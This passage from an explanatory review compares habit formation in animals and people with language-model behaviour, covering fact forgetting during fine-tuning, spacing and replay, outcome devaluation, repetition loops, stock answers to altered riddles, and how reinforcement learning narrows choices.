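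After the twentieth fact, the researchers tested the model on the first nineteen. The table gives strict accuracy, averaged over three runs. In distillation, a copy of the model has the fact in its context, and the model being trained learns to match the copy's probabilities without having the fact in its own context.

| How the model learned every fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
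| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on answers written by the copy | 13% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 27–31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

With a different set of invented facts, the scores were 3% for repeated statements and 37% for varied examples.

The difference may arise because varied examples store a fact more securely, or because they do less damage to facts already stored. To find out, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the kind of training separately for the first fact and for the later ones. They repeated this with 24 different first facts.

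| Training of the first fact | Accuracy after ten repeated-statement facts | Accuracy after ten varied-example facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

On average, varied training of the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varied training of the first fact changed accuracy on that fact by −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1). Varying the first fact's training may therefore have a small effect in either direction, but varied examples mainly helped by protecting other facts from being forgotten.

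The researchers did not identify the mechanism. One possibility is that when every training step has the same answer, gradient descent can lower the loss by making that answer more likely whatever the question. This would work less well when the examples have many different questions and answers. Consistent with this explanation, 69% of the wrong answers about completely lost facts in the repeated-statement runs contained something from a later fact.

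However, the repeated statements also changed the weights more in total, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, so some of the benefit of variety may come from smaller updates. They tested whether the updates interfered because they changed the model in similar directions. A penalty that made the directions more distinct brought no clear improvement, but the directions had overlapped by less than 1% to begin with.

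Varied examples did not stop the model from forgetting. It still failed more than half the questions about earlier facts, and its average score on unrelated benchmark questions fell from 81% to 62%.

Variety can also reduce recall of the exact examples that repetition would have strengthened. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a model that answers search queries with web addresses. For each of 3.8 million addresses, one version trained on 16 different examples once each, and another trained on two examples eight times each. The varied version put the correct address first 12 percentage points more often for new queries, but 55 points less often for the two examples that both versions had trained on.

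These results seem to conflict with those of Kopiczko and colleagues, whose models solved more new problems after many passes through a few worked solutions. That fine-tuning may mainly have brought out abilities the models already had, whereas the invented facts and web addresses were new associations.

### What remains of a forgotten fact

A model that fails every question about a fact may still retain some of what it learned. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 such cases in the repeated-statement runs and measured the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. In the median case, 69% of the original gain remained. If learning had raised the log-probability from −40 to −10, keeping 69% of the gain would leave it at −19.3. The sentence would be about 11,000 times less likely than just after learning, but still about a billion times more likely than before learning.

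The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork make a similar distinction in human memory between storage strength (how well a memory is established) and retrieval strength (how easily it comes to mind). Interference from other memories mainly lowers retrieval strength. The phrase "as strong as its practice" is therefore ambiguous, because practice could leave a lasting trace that later learning makes hard to use.

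The log-probabilities are only indirect evidence for such a trace in the model. They come from one sentence per fact, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the model could recover the answers. Training on later facts could also have made statements in the same format more likely in general.

Savings are a more direct test. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) defines them as faster reacquisition after apparent forgetting. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own savings in the nineteenth century by comparing how long he took to learn lists of syllables with how long he took to relearn them. Researchers later used savings to qualify the early reports of catastrophic forgetting in networks.

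A fine-tuned network may learn an old fact faster than a network with random weights just because it already knows the language. A fairer test, which O'Neill and colleagues did not run, would compare how quickly the twenty-fact models relearn a lost fact with how quickly they learn an equally strange new one.

A trace can also outlast the behaviour and then disappear. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial language with several levels of rules, and fine-tuning then suppressed some of the rules. After short fine-tuning, the networks relearned most levels much faster than networks that started from random weights. After long fine-tuning, only the top level kept this advantage, and the lower levels took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. The likelihood that O'Neill and colleagues measured might also have disappeared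 if the model had learned many more facts.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the savings test to speech models that have lost their first language after learning a second. The researchers retrain the models on the first language and count the training steps each model needs to reach a fixed accuracy. They also swap groups of layers between models to find which layers make relearning faster.

### The spacing effect

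People usually remember material better if they spread their practice out than if they repeat it all at once. This is the spacing effect, which Ebbinghaus also discovered. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several causes, and more than one may be right:

- Repeating something that is still fresh may produce a memory that fades faster. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) credits this account to Pavlik and Anderson (2005). In such models, a repetition contributes t^(−d) to the memory's strength, where t is the time since the repetition and d is its decay rate. If d is 0.8 after an immediate repetition and 0.4 after a delayed one, the delayed one contributes about six times as much 100 hours later. (The rates are invented.)
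- Changes within a synapse may take time to become lasting. In the synapse model of *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015), fast changes gradually pass into slower hidden ones. Three strengthening events had the largest effect 100 time steps later if they were about 40 steps apart.
- Practice at different times may link the memory to more varied circumstances, any of which can later serve as a reminder.

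Error-driven learning alone does not explain the spacing effect. A model that has partly forgotten something makes a larger error and so receives a larger correction, but the extra correction does not make up for what was forgotten. Suppose each repetition removes half the error, and half the memory fades during a gap. Two immediate repetitions bring the memory from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. With a gap between them, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 before the second repetition raises it to 0.63. If both memories then fade at the same rate, the spaced one remains weaker. A spacing effect requires something more, such as slower fading after spaced practice.

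Interference from other material can cause forgetting between repetitions. In the three-weight example, training in the order A, A, B, B leaves the answer to A at 0.25, while A, B, A, B leaves it at 0.81. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) describes a similar benefit in physics students. Those who alternated between different kinds of problem remembered more and solved problems better than those who practised one kind at a time. The paper adds that standard networks also retain more when their tasks alternate. These results support mixing material, but mixing usually spaces out the repetitions too, so they don't isolate the effect of the gaps.

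Some computer simulations produce a spacing effect without training anything. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) stored sentences as lists of numbers and added more noise to older entries. They stored each fact three times and tested retrieval after 30 simulated days. Widely spaced facts scored 99% and massed ones 23%. But the newest copy of a widely spaced fact was 14 days old at the test, while all copies of a massed fact were 30 days old. Without the added noise, every schedule scored near the maximum, so the result follows from the rule that old entries become noisy.

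In a follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (2026), Barman and colleagues found a spacing effect in two stores that retrieve entries by meaning, but not in a keyword search. These results concern how a system searches stored entries, so they do not predict how repeated text will change a model's weights.

### Scheduled review and replay in training

Flashcard programs use the spacing effect by showing a card again at longer and longer intervals. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied SuperMemo-2, a flashcard scheduling rule, to language models learning newer versions of Wikipedia articles. Before each update, their program scores an example from 0 to 5 by how well the model predicts it. An example that scores below 3 is due again at the next step. One that always scores 4 is due at intervals of 1, 6, 15 and then 38 steps.

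The researchers compared this schedule with training on new text alone and with two other ways of choosing old and new examples. All three review methods could fill up to 20% of each batch with old text. The table gives accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Training | TinyLlama, old facts | TinyLlama, new facts | Llama-3.2-3B, old facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.3% | 13.1% | 50.2% |
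| New text only | 11.7% | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 25.2% | 13.6% | 46.2% |
| Hardest examples | 27.4% | 38.8% | not tested |
| Spaced schedule | 49.0% | about 20% | 51.6% |

The schedule preserved old knowledge best, but there are reasons to doubt that spacing was the cause. No version repeated the same examples equally often without gaps, so the experiment didn't compare spaced with massed practice. Training was also too short to allow much spacing. The paper describes batches of 512 examples and a single pass through about 31,700 new ones, which comes to about 77 steps. That leaves room for about 7,900 old examples from a pool as large as the new set, so most of the pool could never have appeared.

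The scores are hard to interpret. Guessing would give 25%, so a score of 11.7% may mean that the model had trouble answering in the required format. The benefit also depended on the exact share of old text in the training data. TinyLlama got about 50% of the questions about old facts right when that share was 20%, but only about 23% when it was 5% or 35%. If well-timed review were the main cause, we would expect a more gradual change.

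A direct test of spacing would show models the same text the same number of times, vary only the gaps between repetitions, and keep the same distance between the last exposure and the test. Such comparisons are hard to find. Chang and colleagues, for instance, always left 100 steps between repetitions.

There is better evidence that mixing old material with new helps. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Moving some of the web text into the second stage, without changing the total number of training steps, lowered the loss on new specialised examples, even though specialised data now made up a smaller share of that stage. The improvement was equivalent to having 1.09 times as much specialised data for code, and 1.87 times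 as much in the best case.

In larger models, mixing general text into the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on a web navigation task by up to 4.5% and on questions in Basque by up to 2%. Complementary learning systems theory explains why mixing should protect old knowledge, but here it also improved learning of the new tasks. Kotha and Liang suggest that mixing makes the start of fine-tuning more stable and keeps the model from fitting the accidental details of a small dataset.

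Hippocampal replay reactivates particular recent episodes, while Kotha and Liang used new samples of the same general kind of text that the model had trained on before. The benefit depended on how unfamiliar the new subject was. When they moved three quarters of the code examples into the first stage of training, adding web text to the second stage no longer helped.

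## What a habit is, and which training signals could form one

Repetition can make a language model recite a text, but the recitation would be a habit only in a loose sense. Researchers who study animals call a response a habit if a cue triggers it and it continues after its outcome has lost its value. By this definition, someone who has stirred sugar into her tea ten thousand times has no habit of stirring if she stops the day she gives up sugar.

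Frequency is therefore a possible cause of habits, not part of the definition. The evidence that more practice produces such habits in people is mixed. In language models, neither next-token training nor training by reward strengthens an output merely because the model has produced it before.

### Outcome devaluation

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets. It may press because it wants a pellet, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing. The rat behaves the same way in both cases as long as it is hungry.

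Outcome devaluation tests whether a rat presses a lever for the pellets or out of habit. The experimenter first makes the rat stop wanting the pellets, for example by letting it eat its fill, and then offers the lever again. The lever delivers nothing during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn during it that pressing brings something it no longer wants. A rat that was pressing for the pellets should stop, while a rat that was pressing out of habit should continue. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call pressing for the pellets goal-directed.

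Another test, contingency degradation, leaves the pellets attractive but changes the effect of pressing. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a response now prevents the reward from arriving. A habit should persist after this change too, at least for a while.

A rat that keeps pressing has not necessarily formed a habit, because it may still want the pellets a little. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that incomplete devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue for a reward prompts the action that earns it. Weak devaluation did not affect these responses, but strong and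 complete devaluation greatly reduced them.

Behavior can also look habitual when a person does not know its consequences well. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes they knew had become worthless. However, the patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so they may have continued because of this gap in knowledge rather than strong habits.

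### Stored values and repeated actions

Theories disagree about what training leaves behind in the animal. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that habits rest on stored reward values. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, explain that an animal of this kind chooses the action with the highest long-run value, without considering its present needs or what causes what. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, give a standard formula for learning such a value, Q:

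new Q = Q + a(reward − Q)

The small number a sets the speed of learning. The rat stores in Q how much reward pressing has brought, but not what the reward was. When the pellets lose their value, Q stays the same until the rat presses again and gets a disappointing result.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig removed reward from the account altogether. In *Habits without values* (2019), they argue that habits develop because recent actions directly strengthen the tendency to repeat them. A simple rule of this kind is

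new H = H + a(action − H)

where H is the strength of the habit in a particular situation. The action counts as 1 if the animal performs it and as 0 if the animal does something else. If a is 0.1, the first press raises H from 0 to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. Each press closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so ten presses bring H to 0.65.

If every press earns a pellet with a value of 1, Q follows the same curve, so ordinary training can't show which of the two the rat is learning. The table continues the example after the pellets become worthless.

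| Stage | Stored value, Q | Habit strength, H |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| After ten presses that earn good pellets | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Immediately after devaluation | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| After ten more presses that earn worthless pellets | 0.23 | 0.88 |

Both accounts explain why a rat still presses immediately after the pellets are devalued. But if the rat keeps earning pellets it doesn't want, the stored value of pressing (Q) falls while the habit strength (H) grows. The accounts also differ when rewards are occasional. If only one press in five earns a good pellet, Q settles at around 0.2, but H still approaches 1.

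The idea that repetition alone is enough to form a habit is more than a century old. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes two laws proposed by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Under his law of effect, rewarded actions become more likely, and under his less famous law of exercise, people tend to repeat their past actions whether or not they were rewarded.

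The repetition rule can preserve a good choice but can't find one, so *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) combines it with a goal-directed system that makes most of the early choices. The habit system learns from the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one, and so comes to mimic the goal-directed system. Later, both systems influence the choice, and the more certain one has more influence.

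Habits may have more than one mechanism. Melnikoff and colleagues describe a proposal that people combine familiar actions into a single unit. For example, someone decides to make tea because she wants some, but putting the teabag in the pot then automatically triggers pouring the water, without her considering the outcome of that step. In an experiment, Morris and Cushman found signs of both stored values and such combined sequences in the same task.

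### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

If repetition trains habits in the brain, some signal should represent the difference between what an animal does and what it usually does in that situation. Theorists call this difference an action prediction error. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues looked for this signal in the tail (rear part) of the striatum, a structure in the basal ganglia (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025).

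In their task, a mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. It then had to choose the left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high, and a correct choice earned a reward. The researchers measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor.

In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the opposite side of its body, and it hardly responded to the reward. Several results suggest that this was more than a signal of movement:

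- In nine mice, the response was smaller at the end of training than at the beginning. Changes in the animals' speed and turning could not fully explain the decline.
- The response was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.
- When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger response in six mice. White noise alone produced no significant response when the mice were exploring freely.

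An unexpectedly large or small reward did not significantly change the response. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, another part of the same structure, did respond to such surprises, as the value account requires.

The researchers then used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as the mice made their choice, using weaker light in ten mice and stronger light in seven. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the choice that the extra dopamine had accompanied. The light did not make them more likely to make that choice on the same trial, and they did not seek out a place where they received it, so it seems to have acted neither as a command to move nor as a reward. Releasing the dopamine later, when the mice learned the outcome, did not produce the bias.

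Eleven mice that lost the tail of the striatum before training learned more slowly than ten control mice and never became as accurate. But when the researchers briefly silenced cells there in other mice, they found no significant effect early in training. The effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials. The region may have begun to control a choice that the mice had first learned by other means.

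A computer model behaved similarly. With only the repetition signal, it never learned the task, because it started by going left and right equally often and kept doing so. It learned with only a reward signal, and learned faster with both. Once rewards had become predictable, the researchers let the reward system's action weights fade, which passed control to the repetition system. They assumed this fading, but cite evidence for it in the striatum.

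These experiments are good evidence that a brain can learn from repeating an action, but they show less about habits. None of the main experiments tested whether the mice would keep making the same choices once the reward was worthless. Dopamine in this region also responds to threats, as Greenstreet and colleagues saw in the same mice.

The choice of animals also weakens the finding that the signals did not respond to reward. The researchers excluded eight mice whose signals did respond, because this suggested that the recording fibres had missed the target. They examined the brains of six of these mice to check, but excluding mice for this response makes its absence in the rest less informative.

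### Whether practice creates habits in people

The strongest evidence that practice creates habits comes from rats. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* cites experiments by Adams and by Thrailkill and Bouton in which overtraining (practice far beyond what learning requires) made rats less sensitive to devaluation. It also cites Garr and colleagues, who did not find this effect.

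In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported a similar result in people. Participants earned foods, then ate one of them until they were tired of it. Those with more training were less likely to reduce their responses for that food. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining. Two repeated the original experiment, two used a task in which people respond to avoid something unpleasant, and one tested whether people respond by mistake for rewards that have become worthless.

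These failures don't show that people have no habits. De Wit and colleagues note that their tests may be insensitive to the amount of training. They also suggest that people with compulsive disorders fail such tests because their goal-directed control is weak, which fits what Gillan's patients knew about the outcomes.

In the symmetrical revaluation experiments, participants did not respond more habitually after more practice either, although they reported that their actions felt more automatic. A measurable habit may need weeks or months of practice, far longer than most experiments last. Molinero and colleagues report that contingency degradation did not reveal habits in people either.

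Researchers have had more success when they measured whether people favour the choices they have made most often. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. The more often people made a choice during training, the stronger their habit was at the test. This effect was only weakly related to measures of habit based on reward values. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results.

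Wagner and colleagues gave 60 people 600 milliseconds to press the key for a target in one of four positions. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a hidden sequence of twelve positions, which repeated about 280 times over two days. In the other half, the order was random. Occasionally two targets appeared, and the participants could choose between a key that earned a point 80% of the time and one that earned a point 20% of the time. Compared with random blocks, they chose the better key more often when it was next in the sequence and less often when the worse key was next.

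Models in which the sequence gained influence with each repetition fitted these choices better than models based only on reward. There was substantial evidence that 30 of the 60 participants also held the habit back when it conflicted with the better choice. A strong tendency to repeat an action therefore doesn't have to control behaviour.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that repetition alone strengthened the habit, but their experiment does not fully separate repetition from reward. The practised presses also earned points, and the reward-only models stored a single value for each key, regardless of the keys pressed before it. A model with a separate value for each key at each position in the sequence might also have favoured the practised key, because the other keys had rarely earned points in that position.

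Legler and colleagues found a weaker effect. Their 70 participants moved a figure across a grid, four moves at a time, to reach a target score. A default route was always marked. The model that best explained the choices combined reward with a bias towards routes the person had already used. But participants chose the default route only slightly more often in the second half (55%) than in the first (53%; p = 0.055). The researchers say they were not testing habit formation.

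Repetition thus appears to bias people's choices, at least in some tasks. The overtraining experiments failed to support the stronger claim that practised actions persist after they lose their purpose.

### Why next-token training resembles the repetition rule

The repetition rule changes a habit, H, by a(action − H). The next-token update is η(t − p)x, where the target t takes the place of the action, the model's probability p takes the place of H, and x is the activity of the input.

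The formulas are similar, but they describe importantly different things. In the repetition rule, the action is one the animal itself took. During pretraining, a language model only assigns probabilities, and the target is the token that the writer of the text chose.

Bogacz's theory is a closer parallel, because its habit system also learns by copying another system's choices. In pretraining, human writers would take the place of the goal-directed system. They choose words for a purpose, but the model is trained only on the words.

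The model can still take purposes into account. Under the repetition rule, it learns an action for each situation, and the situation can include information about what the outcome is worth. If a text says that a character has given up sugar, the writer is less likely to have her stir it into her tea, and a model that copies the writer's choices can learn this difference. Copying goal-directed behaviour in enough different situations can therefore produce behaviour that changes with the goal, even though no term in the formula represents a goal.

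Training the model on its own outputs makes the likeness exact. Under the next-token rule, tokens sampled from the model's own probabilities don't change those probabilities on average. The simulated mouse without a reward signal kept choosing left and right equally often for the same reason. Chance runs can still shift the probabilities in either direction.

### What a reward strengthens

Reinforcement learning does use the model's own outputs. In its simplest form, the policy gradient, training changes a weight by

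Δw = η (r − b)(t − p) x

Now t is 1 for the token that the model itself produced, r is the reward for the whole answer, and b is the baseline that the reward is compared with. The last part of the formula is the repetition rule applied to the model's own action. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it. If the two are equal, the answer has no effect. In the three-factor rules for synapses, dopamine plays a role similar to the reward's.

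A common way to set the baseline is to have the model answer the same question several times and average the rewards. The table shows this for eight answers, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Correct answers out of eight | Baseline, b | r − b for each correct answer | r − b for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
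| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

The reward pushes the model strongly toward a rare correct answer and weakly toward a correct answer it almost always gives. If the model gives the same answer eight times, the reward doesn't strengthen or weaken that answer, whether it is correct or wrong. Other parts of the training can still change the weights, such as a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model.

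If the baseline b were always 0 and every answer received a reward of 1, each sampled answer would become more likely, exactly as under the repetition rule. Even then, the changes would cancel on average, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely.

Reward can nevertheless strengthen a phrase that does nothing useful, because every token in an answer shares the same reward. Suppose four of the eight answers are correct, and a stock phrase happens to appear in three of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. The pushes on the phrase are +0.5 three times and −0.5 once, which add up to +1, so the phrase becomes more likely whether or not it contributed to the correct answers. If it had appeared in two correct answers and two wrong ones, the pushes would have added up to zero.

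Once the phrase appears in all eight answers, in similar contexts, it should stop becoming more likely. The rewards' differences from their average always add up to zero, so the updates from the correct and wrong answers roughly cancel. For the same reason, the reward no longer makes the phrase less likely, even if it is useless. The phrase can become less likely only if the model sometimes leaves it out and gets a higher reward when it does.

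Withdrawing the reward also has a different effect from what we would expect in an animal. If a rat's lever stops delivering pellets, the stored value of pressing falls with every press. If a company continues training but gives every answer zero reward, the group average is also zero, so this part of the training changes nothing. The behaviour would then continue without reward even if nothing like a habit had formed.

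## Habit-like behaviour in language models

Language models sometimes repeat a sentence endlessly, give the stock answer to a riddle whose wording has changed, keep to one strategy after reinforcement learning, or learn less easily after long training. People call all four habits, but animal researchers use the word for behaviour that continues after its outcome has lost its value. No published study appears to have tested a language model for this. The four behaviours also have different causes, and repetition during training only partly explains them.

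### Repetition loops

Under greedy decoding, a model always picks its most probable next token, and it sometimes repeats the same sentence over and over. People rarely do this. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of sentences in a large collection of Wikipedia articles were immediate repeats. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on that collection, showed it sentences repeated up to 100 times, and measured how probable each word was at every repetition.

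When a sentence had appeared once before, more than 90% of its words were more probable the second time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. A model using greedy decoding produces such sentences itself, so it easily starts a loop.

Suppose that after a few copies of a sentence, the probability of another copy is 0.9. A model that samples from its probabilities would repeat the sentence about nine more times on average. Under greedy decoding, it would repeat it indefinitely, because another copy would always be the most probable continuation.

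The rise and levelling off look like the repetition rule for habits, in which each action closes part of the remaining gap to full strength. However, the model's weights don't change. The effect depends on attention to the earlier copies in the context, so it disappears in a new conversation without them. Schulz and Scheuber call this an in-context state, as opposed to a lasting state, which survives into a new conversation. Xu and colleagues also supplied the copies themselves, so the model doesn't need to have written the sentence, whereas the repetition rule strengthens what an animal has done.

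Recent models still repeat themselves. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, tested models that listen and speak at the same time. They played each model 40 recorded conversations for up to an hour. Moshi fell into repetition in 65% of these runs and PersonaPlex in 90%. The researchers also inserted the word "purple", which had not occurred before. The more often they inserted it, the more both models used it over the next 20 seconds.

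The researchers could suppress the loops without retraining by lowering the score of every word the model had used recently. They divided positive scores by a fixed penalty and multiplied negative ones by it. With a penalty of 1.25, a score of 5 becomes 4 and a score of −2 becomes −2.5. In Moshi, this alone prevented repetition in every run.

Self-reinforcement was only one cause of the repetition. Both models keep only about the last four minutes of a conversation and discard the rest, including the first entry, which was probably always present during training. Keeping that entry, without any penalty, raised the share of Moshi's runs free of repetition from 35% to 90%.

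A penalty on repetition can also cause harm, because much repetition is useful. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model with a penalty of 1.30 that began to write "I cannot help with thus" because it had already used "that". In 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, the same model kept writing until it reached the length limit, and its code got steadily worse.

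Induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text, are a plausible mechanism for repetition, but probably not the only one. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares them with individual neurons involved in repetition. The two were concentrated in similar layers in one model, but their locations matched poorly in two others. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that attention heads contribute differently to the first few repetitions than to later ones.

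### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, are especially prone to loops. According to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), all kinds of language model can get stuck repeating digits, but it is mainly reasoning models that repeat whole statements.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several reasoning models on problems from a mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training examples, looped in only 4%. If the smaller model had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so the researchers attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

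They explain how with a simple calculation. Suppose that at some point in the working, the teacher takes a step forward 70% of the time and goes back to restate something 30% of the time. The right step forward depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of five possible steps is correct. Training then makes it spread the 70% evenly over all five, so each gets 14%. Restating keeps its 30% and is now the most probable choice, so under greedy decoding the student restates every time.

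Small transformers trained to find paths through simple networks of points kept returning to the start at low randomness, although their training examples contained 70% steps forward and only 30% returns to the start. If practice explained this behaviour, the models would have kept stepping forward instead. They favoured going back because it was easy to learn.

OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest. Sampling more randomly removed most loops, but the student's responses remained longer than its teacher's, because randomness doesn't teach the model which step is correct. The model also becomes more confident in a loop the longer it continues, which Xu and colleagues saw in ordinary text too.

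None of these loops meets the definition of a habit, because repeating the sentence never produced an outcome that could be devalued.

### Familiar answers to altered questions

A stock answer to a riddle is a better candidate for a habit. It comes from the weights, a recognisable cue triggers it, and it comes back in every new conversation.

*Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, is an early source for the idea that language models fall back on the kinds of task most frequent in their training data. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. The researchers then changed a few words in each riddle to remove the trick. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so the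 dates make sense without a trick.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

In about 91% of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models found a trick where none was needed. To check whether memorised text was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that learning a stock answer well can make it harder to produce a new one.

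The comparison with people is less convincing. The researchers left out trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, but the models had evidently met many of the riddles before. People who know the riddle about the horse may also be too quick to mention the horse when the cowboy leaves on Monday. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a more suitable one.

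Gemini 3.1 Pro did not use the tricks on most of the altered riddles, whereas each of the other eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still used them on more than a third. All nine had extended reasoning switched off and were prompted to give a definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. They might do better if they could work through the question first.

However, reasoning doesn't always help. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one, they changed the rabbit-breeding puzzle that produces the Fibonacci numbers so that the rabbits were permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and solved the original puzzle. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, which a model treated as a typing error.

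A wrong answer could mean that the model had missed the change, so the researchers also calculated accuracy over only the attempts where the early working showed that the model had taken in the new condition. By this measure, the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 49% of altered competition problems, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning. On problems from a second collection, the figures were 48% and 56%. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so this is weak evidence that reasoning makes models more rigid. But both models failed about half the time even when they had understood the condition.

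Other tests found similar mistakes. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), models reproduced stock solutions when given 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. In *MedEinst* (2026), models had to diagnose cases in which a detail contradicted the familiar diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than weaker models on ordinary cases but wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis more often, at a rate of 61%. Model size had no clear relation to how often models made this mistake.

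These results support the comparison with habits in one respect, since a familiar cue can trigger a practised response that the situation doesn't call for. But changing a question changes which answer is correct without making the usual outcome worthless. A rat that presses a new lever because it looks like the old one may still be pressing it to get food. Similarly, a model that mistakes an altered riddle for the original gives an answer that would have been right for the original. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a trick is statistically reasonable if nearly all riddle-like questions in the training data contain one.

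### What reinforcement learning narrows

Reinforcement learning might make a model more likely to persist with a familiar action, because that action usually earns the reward. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues tested this in a simple game where they could calculate the best choice (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026).

In the game, a key normally opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. A failed attempt looks the same in both cases. If the lock has changed in a fraction ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures is

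π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

If ν is 5%, one failure raises this probability to 21% and a second raises it to 57%. The hammer becomes the better choice at about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by someone who chose the hammer with probability π(k). They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for getting past the chest. The table shows how often the models chose the hammer.

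| How often the lock changes | Failures of the key | Ideal belief that it has changed | Hammer, before reinforcement learning | Hammer, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of games | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of games | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of games | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

The models became more decisive, using the hammer less where the key was still the better choice and more where it wasn't. If reward simply strengthened the action that had earned the most rewards, use of the key should have increased in every row.

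However, none of 90 runs learned to switch when the training games rarely showed the hammer at the right moment, in at most one of 232 decisions after two failures. Reinforcement learning instead reduced the small initial probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The model almost never tried the hammer, so it was almost never rewarded for that choice, while it continued to receive rewards for using the key.

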